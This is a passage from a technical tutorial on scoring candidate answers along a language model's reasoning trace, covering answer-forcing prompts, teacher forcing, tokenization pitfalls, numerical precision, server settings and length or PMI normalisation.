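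The closing marker alone is rarely enough, because many models start their reply with an explanation. The probability that the reply begins with the bare string "18" may then be tiny, even if the model would almost certainly go on to give 18 as its answer. The prompt therefore has to continue past the marker to the exact point where the answer begins.

### What published templates presuppose

For multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues closed the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and opened a field in JSON, a common data format:

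`{ "answer": "`

The next token should then be the letter of an option. This depends on an instruction given before the reasoning began, which told the model to reply in JSON with only a letter under the key "answer". Without it, nothing earlier in the context would explain the field. They recorded a letter's logit only if the letter was among the 20 most likely next tokens, and they chose the template that most often made the model answer immediately with one of the four letters. For open-ended questions, the nearest equivalent of this criterion is high covered mass. High covered mass is useful, but a prompt can concentrate probability on the candidates and still favour the wrong one.

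The template in Scalena and colleagues suits mathematical answers. After the end-of-thinking marker comes:

`Therefore, the final answer is \boxed{`

The command `\boxed` comes from LaTeX, a typesetting language, and mathematics datasets often use it to mark the final answer. The template requires a model that has learned this convention and a candidate written in LaTeX. The word "Therefore" also implies that the reasoning is finished, which is true only of the last prefix. Scalena and colleagues call the suffix "itself a soft intervention", because it pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept reasoning.

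*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* uses a different answer prompt for each task. The prompt opens a JSON field for option letters, `\boxed{` for numbers, and a tool call that stops just before the tool's name for choosing a software tool. The model has instructions to use each format. The paper reads the most likely next token as the numeric answer, so it keeps only questions whose correct answer is a single token. With a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits, only the answers 0 to 9 would qualify. A longer wrong answer can still begin with the same token as the correct answer.

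Scalena and colleagues measured how often different answers begin with the same token, which is a problem when a study uses only the first token. On one competition problem, Qwen3-14B went through 420, 406, 40 and 44 before ending on 49, and all of these begin with the token "4". They discarded traces with such collisions. These were about 8% to 9% of each model's traces overall, but 57% of one model's traces on one set of competition problems. A study that scores complete candidates doesn't need to discard these traces.

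The format also determines how the researcher writes each candidate. After `\boxed{`, one half is written `\frac{1}{2}` and a closing brace ends the answer. Inside a JSON string, a quotation mark ends the answer and every backslash is doubled, giving `\\frac{1}{2}`. A candidate in the wrong notation can receive a low score even when the model strongly favours that answer. Both formats mark where the answer ends, whereas after "The final answer is" a model could follow 18 with a full stop, a line break or the word "rolls".

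### Five answer suffixes compared

Wang and Zhu tested how much the wording matters by forcing answers with five suffixes after the first tenth of the reasoning. They used 100 problems each for Qwen3-32B with thinking and Qwen3-8B without it, and also report results for GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives the percentage of forced answers that were correct and, in brackets, how many percentage points lower this was than for free continuations. The free continuations scored 80%, 78% and 94% for the three models.

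| Suffix | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Original", with `\boxed{` | 35% (45) | 27% (51) | 26% (68) |
| "Natural", with `\boxed{` | 41% (39) | 28% (50) | 23% (71) |
| "Soft", with `\boxed{` | 35% (45) | 29% (49) | 18% (76) |
| "Direct", with "Final answer:" | 17% (63) | 16% (62) | 11% (83) |
| "Plain", for a bare number | 5% (75) | 22% (56) | 0% (94) |

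With the `\boxed` suffixes, the shortfall was 39 to 45 points for Qwen3-32B and 39 to 76 points across all three models. With the other two suffixes, it was 56 to 94 points. No suffix closed the gap, so one badly worded suffix doesn't explain the difference between forced and free answers, but the size of that difference depends heavily on the suffix. At the same point in the same reasoning, Qwen3-32B was right 41% of the time with one suffix and 5% with another.

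Each model did best with a different suffix, but with 100 problems, most of the differences among the `\boxed` suffixes are small enough to be chance. Wang and Zhu also ranked the suffixes by how unnatural they expected each to be for the models, and the ranking exactly matched the order of the average shortfalls. This weakly supports their explanation that unnatural suffixes cause larger shifts, because there were only five suffixes and the ranking was based on judgement.

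This experiment measured generated answers, not candidate likelihoods. The model wrote its most likely next token at each step, and a program marked the result right or wrong. Such a result can exaggerate a small change in probability or hide a large one. Before the first sentence of the baker trace, 12 has a probability of 0.30 and 18 has 0.24. A different suffix that moved 0.04 from 12 to 18 would change the generated answer from wrong to right. After the first sentence, a suffix could lower 12 from 0.60 to 0.35 and raise 18 from 0.16 to 0.30 without changing the generated answer. The table therefore gives good reason to expect that answer scores depend on the prompt, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much.

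Generated answers also have to pass through a parser. Wang and Zhu stopped generation at the first closing brace or after 64 tokens. Taken literally, stopping at the first closing brace would cut `\frac{1}{2}` short. They also found and fixed an error in their code for trimming answers, which changed the grading of 90 results. They found no failures due only to format among the 208 cases from Qwen3-32B. But that check doesn't cover GPT-OSS-120B with the "plain" suffix, where the score of exactly 0% could be partly due to parsing. Teacher forcing avoids these errors because the researcher supplies the whole answer and its end marker.

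A suffix can also produce correct answers, so a correct forced answer doesn't prove that the model would have reached it without the suffix. On problems that Wang and Zhu counted as unsolvable for the model, 9% to 16% of forced answers were marked correct.

### Comparing two readouts

Changing the wording tests only one way of reading an answer from the model. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compares its teacher-forced template with a second log-probability readout in an appendix. A second readout is especially valuable in that study because its models reason in internal vectors instead of text, so the researcher can't check a score against a written step.

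A researcher could make the same comparison for written reasoning by scoring the strings "12" and "18" after one template, then asking whether the answer is 18 and scoring "Yes" and "No". The two sets of probabilities needn't be equal, because the questions differ. If the probabilities of "18" and "Yes" rise at the same sentence, the timing is less likely to come from the template. If only one rises, the researcher should report the change for that readout alone.

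### Testing the prompt

The researcher can choose a prompt and measure its influence in four steps.

1. Write several prompts that differ in one respect at a time: whether they close the thinking block, how they word the request and which format they open.
2. Take traces of questions that the main study won't use. At the last prefix, which contains the complete reasoning, score the candidates with each prompt. Record how often the top candidate matches the answer the model really gave, along with the covered mass.
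3. Discard prompts that often fail this test, and choose the main prompt from the rest before looking at any earlier prefixes.
4. Score the traces in the study with the main prompt and at least two others that passed. Report every candidate's lowest and highest score at each prefix.

Using separate traces prevents the researcher from choosing the prompt that gives the most interesting curves. With 100 traces, an agreement rate of 95% in step 2 has a standard error of about 2 points, so a difference between 95% and 97% means little. Each added prompt increases the number of strings to score, but a large study can limit the extra prompts to a random sample of its traces.

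The next table applies step 4 to the baker trace, again with invented numbers. It shows the probability of 18 under three prompts. Prompt A is the one used so far.

| Reasoning so far | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, question only | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| First sentence | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| First two sentences | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
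| All three sentences | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The second sentence raises the probability of 18 under all three prompts, by 0.44, 0.29 and 0.50, but the point at which 18 becomes the most likely answer may depend on the prompt. For example, if prompt B gives 12 a probability of 0.45 after the second sentence, 18 overtakes it one sentence later than under prompt A. Averaging the three prompts would hide this difference, so researchers should also provide a separate curve for each prompt.

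All three prompts would pass the test in step 2, even though their results differ by 0.31 one sentence earlier in the reasoning. By the last prefix, the reasoning usually states the answer, and the model only has to copy it. In the baker trace, the text just before the prompt is "12 + 6 = 18." The model would also have stopped reasoning there without the prompt. At an early prefix, the answer isn't in the text yet, and the prompt makes the model stop sooner than it would have.

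Wang and Zhu report that, for Qwen3-32B with thinking, the shortfall of forced answers fell from 54 points after a tenth of the reasoning to about 5 points after seven tenths. A researcher who tested the suffix only near the end would have found close agreement and missed the earlier gap. Part of that gap may be genuine, because an immediate answer can differ from an eventual one. A researcher can't tell from agreement at the last prefix how much of the earlier gap comes from the prompt, and an early prefix has no real answer to compare with, because the model didn't stop there.

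## Computing the probability of each candidate

Once the researcher has chosen the candidate set, the cuts and the answer prompt, a program can compute every score from the model's token probabilities. Let z₁ to zₘ be the tokens of candidate a, including a marker that ends the answer. As before, q is the question, r₁…rₖ the reasoning up to the cut, and s the answer prompt. The answer score is

ℓₖ(a) = Σ log p(zᵢ | q, r₁…rₖ, s, z₁…zᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to m

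Li and colleagues use this formula. They point out that teacher forcing supplies the earlier tokens of the candidate as context but doesn't set their probabilities to 1. An unlikely first token therefore lowers the score of the whole candidate, even if every later token is likely given the tokens before it.

For each reasoning prefix, the program does the following:

1. Write the candidate in its fixed form, add the end marker and convert the result to tokens.
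2. Place these tokens after the tokens of the question, the reasoning prefix and the answer prompt.
3. Run the network once over the whole sequence, which gives a probability for every possible next token at every position.
4. For each candidate token, read its log-probability from the position just before it.
5. Add these log-probabilities, leaving out the question, the reasoning and the answer prompt.
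6. Repeat for the other candidates, then compute the covered mass and the normalised scores.

Each candidate needs only one run of the model because the program already has all the candidate's tokens. The most common mistake is an off-by-one error in the token positions in step 4. To catch it, the researcher can let the model generate an answer, record the log-probabilities that the software reports, and then score the same tokens by teacher forcing. The two sets of log-probabilities should agree almost exactly.

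The next table shows the calculation for the baker trace after its first sentence, using invented token probabilities. The answer prompt ends in `\boxed{`, and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits.

| Candidate | First digit | Second digit | Closing brace | Product | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| 18 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.16 | −1.83 |
| 13 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 | −3.21 |

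### Marking the end of the answer

Without the closing brace, a candidate's score would include the probability of every answer that begins with the same tokens. The string "1" would score 0.85, which includes the probability of 12, 13, 18 and 150. If the model closes the brace right after "1" with probability 0.01, the answer 1 has a probability of only 0.85 × 0.01, or about 0.009. With a tokenizer that stores numbers up to 999 as single tokens, the score of "1" would exclude 150 but still include 1.5 and 1,500.

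The size of the error from omitting an end marker depends on how often the model would continue the string. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (Lei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) computes the probability of the correct answer to 60 competition problems after `\boxed{`, counting only the tokens of the integer. The answers lie between 0 and 999, so a three-digit answer loses little accuracy without an end marker, but the score of 7 could include the probability of 70 and 700. The paper reports an answer probability of 0.51 after the full reasoning and 0.39 after a short list of its main conclusions. Part of the error cancels in this comparison because the answer is the same in both cases, but in a set of different candidates the error would favour the shorter answers.

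A good end marker can't be part of a longer answer. A full stop doesn't work for numbers, because "18." is also the start of "18.5". A closing brace or a quotation mark works. After a prompt in plain words, the token that ends the model's reply also works, but the candidate's probability then excludes replies that give the candidate and add a full stop or another sentence before that token.

Tokenizers can also merge the end marker with the characters around it. For example, the answer `\frac{1}{2}` ends in a closing brace, and many tokenizers store two closing braces as one token. Li and colleagues tokenize the answer and its end marker together, which produces the merged token where there is one. The marker can also merge with the text after it, for example if the model closes a formula with the single token `}$`. For a plain number, the researcher can correct for this by summing the probabilities,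 at the marker's position, of all tokens that begin with a closing brace.

### Where the prompt meets the answer

Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "Charles" with a leading space and "Charles" without one are different tokens. A researcher who scores "Charles Darwin" after "The final answer is" without adding a space is scoring the text "The final answer isCharles Darwin", which the model would almost never write. vLLM, an open-source server for running language models, has a setting for banning words that encodes each word both with and without the leading space.

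Moving the space to the end of the prompt can leave the context ending in a separate space token, which rarely comes before a word in ordinary text. It is usually better to end the prompt at "is" and begin the candidate with the space. Numbers may need different treatment, because some tokenizers attach spaces to words but keep them separate from digits.

Symbols and digits can also merge across the join. Many tokenizers have a single token for an opening brace followed by a backslash, so if the prompt ends in `\boxed{` and the candidate is `\frac{1}{2}`, the join falls in the middle of that token. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes would split 1859 into "185" and "9". If the prompt ends in "Year: 1" and the researcher scores "859", the score is for "1" followed by "859", a sequence the tokenizer never produces for that number.

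The researcher can check the join in two ways:

- Convert the prompt to tokens, then convert the prompt and the candidate together. The first list should match the start of the second exactly. If it doesn't, moving a space or a symbol across the join often solves the problem.
- Let the model generate its most likely answer after the prompt, and compare the tokens it writes with those of the same answer in the candidate set. They should be identical.

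After these checks, storing the token numbers and sending them to the server is safer than sending text. SGLang, another open-source server, accepts them through a field called `input_ids`. SGLang also has commands that convert text to tokens and back, but when converting chat messages to tokens, it by default turns a final assistant message into a user message, which would put half-finished reasoning in the wrong role. Explicitly setting `add_generation_prompt` keeps the messages as given. When encoding a candidate separately, the researcher should also turn off special tokens, because some tokenizers otherwise put a start-of-text token in front of it.

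Even when a token boundary falls cleanly between the prompt and the candidate answer, the score covers only one way of splitting the answer into tokens. If the vocabulary contains "18", "1" and "8", the model can write 18 as one token or two. Scoring only the standard tokenisation therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of the string. The bound is usually close, because developers train models mostly on text in its standard tokenisation.

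### Covered mass and normalised scores

In terms of the answer scores, the covered mass C and the normalised score q are:

Cₖ = Σ exp ℓₖ(a), summed over the candidate set

qₖ(a) = exp ℓₖ(a) / Cₖ

Computing these formulas directly can fail for long answers. Suppose two candidates have scores of −120 and −122. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of each score rounds to zero, and the program then divides zero by zero. The log-sum-exp method avoids this by subtracting the largest score, b, before taking exponentials:

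log Cₖ = b + log Σ exp(ℓₖ(a) − b)

qₖ(a) = exp(ℓₖ(a) − log Cₖ)

With b = −120, the two exponentials are 1 and 0.14, and the normalised scores are 0.88 and 0.12. The covered mass is about 10⁻⁵², so the model would practically never write either answer, even though the scores look like a clear preference.

The next table shows a less extreme case, with three candidates whose probabilities are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02.

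| Candidate | Answer score | Probability | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.204 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Second | −2.303 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Third | −3.912 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| All three | −0.868 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Subtracting the largest score, −1.204, from every score and exponentiating gives 1, 0.333 and 0.067, which add up to 1.4. The logarithm of 1.4 is 0.336, so log C is −1.204 + 0.336 = −0.868, and C is 0.42. The remaining 0.58 of the probability lies outside the set. In 100 forced answers, the model would give the first candidate about 30 times, not the 71 implied by its normalised score. It would write something outside the set about 58 times, and the normalised scores describe only the other 42 answers.

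Normalised scores can also stay the same while the model's answers change. If one more sentence of reasoning doubled all three probabilities, to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.04, the normalised scores would still be 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05, but the model would give the first answer twice as often and the covered mass would be 0.84. This can happen when the reasoning establishes what kind of answer is required without favouring any of the candidates.

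Li and colleagues' measure of support is also unchanged when every probability doubles, because it subtracts the log-sum-exp of the competing answers' scores from the correct answer's score. They note that small changes in this measure may be unreliable, partly because the candidates do not cover every possible answer. Plotting the candidates' total probability below the normalised curves shows where that risk is greatest.

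When the covered mass at a prefix is low, the missing probability could belong to an answer missing from every source of candidates, to another wording of a listed answer, or to an introductory phrase such as "approximately". Sampling a few forced answers at that prefix usually shows which it is.

The covered mass can also reveal errors in the program. Different answers that include the end marker exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, apart from small rounding errors. In the baker example, scoring "1" and "12" without the closing brace gives 0.85 and 0.61, a total of 1.46. A total above 1 means that the program has left out the end marker, counted a candidate twice or read some probabilities from the wrong position. The same errors can also occur when the total is below 1.

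### Why the first token is not enough

Because 12, 13 and 18 share their first token, scoring only that token would give each a score of 0.85, or one third after normalising. Scoring the complete strings gives normalised scores of 0.75 for 12, 0.20 for 18 and 0.05 for 13.

As Yu and colleagues note, scoring only the first token also works for longer answers that start differently, such as "Charles Darwin" and "Alfred Wallace". But the probability of "Charles" includes "Charles Lyell" and any other Charles, so it is an upper bound on the probability of the full name. The bound is tight when the first token almost determines the rest, as an option letter does. For open-ended answers, the researcher has to score the complete strings to know whether the bound is tight, which takes only a few more tokens.

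### Computing cost

With 40 prefixes, 6 candidates and 10 tokens per candidate, the program scores 40 × 6 × 10 = 2,400 candidate tokens. Estimating the eventual-answer distribution from 16 free continuations of 1,500 tokens at each prefix would require generating 40 × 16 × 1,500 = 960,000 tokens, 400 times as many. The difference in running time can be even larger, because a model generates tokens one after another but can process supplied tokens in parallel.

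The figure of 2,400 assumes that the server processes the reasoning only once. For a 3,000-token chain and a 10-token answer prompt, this adds about 3,400 tokens, plus the question. If the server starts again for each of the 240 combinations of prefix and candidate, it processes about 1,500 reasoning tokens each time on average, or 360,000 in total. The full reasoning in Lei and colleagues' experiment averaged about 16,700 tokens. To score 240 combinations along a chain of that length without reuse, the server would process about two million tokens.

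To avoid this repetition, servers store the intermediate results that the network computes for each token. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the server keeps these results in blocks and reuses them when a new request begins with the same tokens. The server identifies each block by its tokens and all the tokens before them, so changing one token near the start, such as a date in the system instructions, prevents it from reusing any results after that point.

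By default, vLLM does not reuse the cache when a request asks for the log-probabilities of supplied text, because it would then return too few of them. To restore the reuse, the researcher can set `skip_reading_prefix_cache` to false and set `prompt_logprob_start` to one position before the first candidate token, since each position predicts the next token.

### Batching and precision

A batch is a group of sequences that the program processes together. The candidates for one prefix form a natural batch because they share almost all of their text. With a server, it helps to send one candidate first, so that the cache holds the shared text when the others arrive. It also helps to go through the prefixes from shortest to longest. If the researcher builds the batches by hand, shorter candidates need padding tokens to match the longest one. The program must leave the padding out of the sums,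 or short answers will score too low.

The same candidate can receive slightly different scores in different runs. According to the description of prefix caching for vLLM, caching does not change outputs, but according to SGLang, logits can vary slightly depending on the other requests in the batch and whether the text is already in the server's cache. SGLang's `--enable-deterministic-inference` option removes this variation.

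These differences come from rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. Lei and colleagues used it for their scores. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 0.125, so rounding can change a logit in that range by up to 0.0625. This alone can change the ratio between two token probabilities by about 6%, and the errors can add up over a long candidate.

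The program should convert the logits to 32-bit numbers before computing log-probabilities, and sum them in at least that precision. This prevents further loss of precision but can't restore digits that the network has already rounded away. To measure the remaining noise, the researcher can score a sample of prefixes twice, first in the usual batches and then one at a time with the cache off. If the scores typically differ by 0.02 between the two runs, a lead of 0.41 to 0.40 is within the noise.

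### Which software returns the probabilities

Lei and colleagues used Hugging Face Transformers, a general library for running models with public weights. It returns the logits at every position, so the six steps need no special features.

As of October 2026, vLLM and SGLang can also score supplied text, which makes them convenient for larger studies. The main setting for this in vLLM is `prompt_logprobs`. Another setting, `prompt_logprob_token_ids`, returns the log-probabilities of chosen tokens at each position, which is useful when an answer can end in several different tokens. vLLM can also force the model to generate a prescribed sequence through `trace_decode_token_ids` while still computing the real log-probabilities, although its developers intend this for debugging and training research. In SGLang, `return_logprob` turns on scoring and `logprob_start_len` sets where it begins. The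 default of −1 returns only the log-probabilities of generated tokens.

Both servers also have scoring features that don't directly measure the probability of a multi-token answer. The scoring endpoints of vLLM and SGLang return the probabilities of chosen tokens at the next position, so a single call can score only one-token answers. SGLang's newer `/v1/decisions` command assigns a one-token label to each option and turns thinking off. A researcher could include a chain of thought only in the input, where the model would process it as quoted text instead of its own reasoning. The command also returns `label_mass`, which concerns the labels and shouldn't be reported as the covered mass of complete answers.

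The `choices` function in SGLang accepts complete strings, but by default it selects the one with the highest average log-probability per token. This average can rank the candidates differently from the summed answer score.

When sampling answers, SGLang by default takes the temperature and nucleus threshold from the model's configuration file. To compare forced answers with the scores, the researcher has to set both values to 1 and turn off other restrictions and penalties.

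Commercial interfaces are much more restrictive. OpenAI's API reference lists log-probabilities for messages the model generates. It also lists an option to return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, which a researcher can pass back in a later request but can't cut after a chosen sentence. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" and describes it as the expected response for GPT-5 series models. This is one user's account, and support can vary between models, so a short test request is the best way to check a particular one.

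Some interfaces may let a user supply the beginning of a reply and then return the most likely next tokens. A researcher can use these to score a candidate answer one token at a time, adding each of its tokens to the reply before requesting the next probabilities. This takes one request per token and works only if each token of the answer is on the returned list. SGLang gives OpenAI's limit as 20 tokens per position. If a token is missing, its probability can't be higher than that of the least likely token on the list, so the researcher can calculate only an upper bound on the candidate's score.

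## Correcting for answer length and alternative wordings

The answer score is the sum of the log-probabilities of a candidate's tokens. Each log-probability is zero or negative, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. An answer that can be worded in many ways can also score low, because its probability is split among the wordings. Researchers who compare multiple-choice options have developed corrections for both problems. When applied to a reasoning trace, some of these corrections change what the scores mean, and some can make support for an answer appear to fall when it is rising.

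### Four scoring rules

Suppose the question is "Who wrote *The Malay Archipelago*?" and the researcher scores two candidates partway through the reasoning. Answer A is "Darwin", a single token with a log-probability of −2.0. Answer B, the correct answer, is "Alfred Russel Wallace". Its four tokens have log-probabilities of −2.50, −0.25, −0.02 and −0.03, which total −2.8. All numbers in this example are invented. The example leaves out the end marker, assuming that the model almost always stops where each string ends.

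EleutherAI, a research group that develops software for testing language models, describes four ways to score such strings. With ℓ(a) for the answer score of candidate a, they are:

- Sum: ℓ(a), with no correction
- Mean per token: ℓ(a) / number of tokens in a
- Mean per byte or character: ℓ(a) / number of bytes or characters in a
- Pointwise mutual information (PMI): ℓ(a) − log P(a | u), where u is a neutral context

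PMI measures how much more likely the answer is in its real context than in a neutral context, a text that reveals nothing about the question. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists an empty string, a start-of-text token and the word "Answer:" as possible neutral contexts. This example uses "The final answer is" with no question before it. In that context, "Darwin" has a log-probability of −6.0 and "Alfred Russel Wallace" has one of −9.0.

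The table applies all four rules. The shares come from a softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.0 | −2.8 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Mean per token | −2.0 | −0.7 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Mean per character | −0.33 | −0.13 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| PMI | 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Darwin scores higher under the sum, and Wallace scores higher under the other three rules. The token mean ranks Wallace first even though the model is less likely to begin with "Alfred" (0.08) than to write "Darwin" (0.14). After "Alfred", the remaining tokens of the name are nearly certain, which raises the average. A token mean therefore raises the score of any answer with a predictable ending, even if the model is unlikely to start it.

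The token mean also depends on which tokens the researcher counts. If the end marker counts as a token with a log-probability of zero, the means become −1.0 and −0.56, and Wallace's share falls from 0.79 to 0.61, though the sums don't change. EleutherAI notes a similar problem when comparing models. Two models can give every string the same probability and still have different token means, because their tokenizers split the strings differently. Dividing the sum by the number of bytes instead of tokens avoids this problem.

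Taking the mean per character or byte makes the scores small, and a softmax over small numbers always gives nearly equal shares. The 0.45 and 0.55 in the table come from dividing by 6 and 21 characters, so they don't show that the model is undecided.

### Only the sum is a probability

The exponential of the sum is the probability that the model writes exactly that string. In 1,000 forced answers, the model would write "Darwin" about 135 times and "Alfred Russel Wallace" about 61 times. Wallace makes up 31% of those 196 answers, which is his share under the sum. The shares of 0.79, 0.55 and 0.90 don't correspond to any such count.

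The exponential of the token mean is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *LUMOS* (2026) calculates it for answers scored after a model's reasoning and calls it a normalised probability. For "Alfred Russel Wallace" it is 0.50, although the model would write the name only 6% of the time. As *MARS* (2024) points out, length-normalised scores don't form a probability distribution. Suppose a model must write a three-digit code and gives each digit a probability of 0.1. Each of the 1,000 codes then has a probability of 0.001 and a geometric mean of 0.1, so the probabilities add up to 1 but the geometric means add up to 100.

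PMI isn't a probability either. In the example, exponentiating it gives 55 and 493, the factors by which the real context makes each answer more likely than the neutral context does. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Its answer probabilities are the model's true probabilities only without normalisation, and with PMI they can exceed 1.

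A softmax over means or PMI scores can still rank answers. But a share of 0.79 from it doesn't measure how often the model would give that answer, and it shouldn't appear on the same axis as normalised scores based on the sum.

### What the corrections do along a trace

Researchers designed these rules to choose between candidate answers at a single point. Along a trace, the candidates stay the same and only the reasoning changes, so some differences between the rules disappear.

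If answer a has n tokens, its token mean after prefix k is ℓₖ(a) / n. Since n is the same at every prefix, dividing by it rescales the answer's curve without changing where the curve rises and falls or the relative sizes of those changes. A researcher following one answer through one trace can therefore use either the sum or the mean.

Comparing two answers is different. The log-odds of B against A is the difference between their scores, ℓₖ(B) − ℓₖ(A). If Δℓ is the change in a score from one prefix to the next, then:

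- With the sum, the log-odds change by Δℓ(B) − Δℓ(A).
- With a fixed offset c(a) subtracted from each answer's score, they change by the same amount, because c(a) is present both before and after the step and cancels.
- With the token mean, they change by Δℓ(B) / n(B) − Δℓ(A) / n(A), and the lengths don't cancel.

PMI subtracts a fixed offset as long as the neutral context stays the same throughout the trace. The table below shows how each rule's score would change if the next sentence of reasoning had one of two effects.

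| Effect of the next sentence | New score of A | New score of B | Change in log-odds, sum | Change, PMI | Change, token mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both gain 0.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| A gains 0.4, B gains 1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

In the first row, the sentence makes both answers 2.2 times as likely, so the odds between them don't change, but Wallace's share under the token mean falls from 0.79 to 0.67. In the second row, the odds of Wallace against Darwin more than double, but Wallace's share under the token mean falls slightly. This happens because "Alfred Russel Wallace" has four times as many tokens as "Darwin", so its log-probability has to rise four times as much for its share to stay the same.

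A fixed offset doesn't affect changes in the log-odds, but it does affect which answer leads and when the lead changes. After the sentence in the second row, the two answers are tied under the sum, while under PMI Wallace has a share of 0.95 and has led from the start. A researcher who reports the sentence at which one answer overtakes another should therefore use the sum.

The neutral context matters for the same reason. If "Alfred Russel Wallace" had a neutral log-probability of −7.5 instead of −9.0, its PMI share at the start would be 0.67 instead of 0.90. Recomputing the neutral score after each sentence would be worse because the offset would then change along the trace and no longer cancel.

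### Surface-form competition

"Alfred Russel Wallace" also loses probability to "Wallace" and "Alfred Wallace", which refer to the same person. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem and gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so a worse option with a more common name can score higher.

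Their remedy was PMI. They found that estimates of an answer's probability without any context varied widely, so they instead estimated it after a short neutral text suited to each task, such as "? the answer is:" for a set of commonsense questions. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) on five of their datasets, with no worked examples given.

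| Dataset | Sum | Token mean | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the size of the model. But it was 10 points worse than the sum on ARC-Easy and 24 points worse than the token mean on HellaSwag.

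Higher accuracy doesn't prove that competing wordings caused the errors, because PMI also removes a model's general preference for common strings. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation more directly in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They defined the competition as the total probability of all the unlisted synonyms of the options. Synonyms can't have more probability than there is outside the list, so the competition is at most 1 − C, where C is the covered mass. It can't change which option leads if

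1 − C < P(leading option) − P(second option)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of the remaining 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would raise the total for "puddle" only to 0.45.

Wiegreffe and colleagues applied this test to six models and three datasets. When they listed the options in the prompt and gave two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. Raising the covered mass didn't always raise accuracy. Listing the options substantially lowered accuracy for OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, which weren't trained to follow instructions. PMI improved accuracy when the prompt didn't list the options, and generally reduced it for the models that did better with the options listed. PMI also creates competition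 between questions, because an answer that suits many questions has a high neutral probability and therefore gets a low PMI score.

These results weaken the case for PMI with current models, nearly all of which are instruction-trained. The problem remains for open-ended questions, where the model doesn't see a list of candidates. Adding the candidates to the answer prompt would raise the covered mass, but it would also expose the model to answers that its reasoning hadn't reached.

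The inequality is useful at every prefix of a trace. In the baker example, the probability outside the list is 0.40 before the first sentence, and the answer 12 leads 18 by only 0.06, so unlisted wordings could reverse the order. After the first sentence, the probability outside the list is 0.20 and the lead is 0.44. From then on, no unlisted wording could change the leader, and any entirely new answer would have a lower probability than the leader.

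### Comparisons since 2024

Later comparisons haven't produced a single best rule. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, chose a rule for each dataset after comparing the accuracy of 15 models. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) follows this approach, using character means for HellaSwag and ARC-Easy and PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Choosing a rule this way requires an answer key. In a trace study, a rule chosen because it ranks the correct answer highly would make the model appear to reach that answer earlier than it did.

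Character and byte means have given mixed results. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that character means often ranked answers better than token means on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, but not for every training method. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian test suite, dividing by bytes lowered the accuracy of most models on tasks where the options differed slightly in length. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that scores on HellaSwag still correlated with answer length after division by bytes. Simply dividing by length doesn't remove the effect, because the tokens of a long answer aren't equally hard to predict.

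*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested a more flexible rule on models that answer questions about images. It divides the log-probability by the number of tokens raised to a power α, so that α = 0 gives the sum and α = 1 the token mean. In the Wallace example, B scores higher than A when α exceeds 0.24, and the model's probabilities don't determine which α is right. Both this rule and PMI helped when the correct option was shorter than the others and hurt when it was longer, and the average gains were small or negative. This is surprising for the length rule, because dividing a negative log-probability by a larger number brings it closer to zero, which favours longer options.

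Qian and colleagues compared no normalisation, character means and PMI as ways to follow a model's progress during training. They used 26 small models and checked whether scores rose steadily, differed clearly from chance and ranked the models consistently. Character means won 55% of their comparisons. PMI won 66% of the comparisons on separation from chance, but only 18% on steady improvement. In three larger models, PMI's share on separation from chance fell to 17%. These results support a slight preference for character means when comparing versions of a model on benchmarks, but they aren't evidence about the steps of a single trace, where the model doesn't change.

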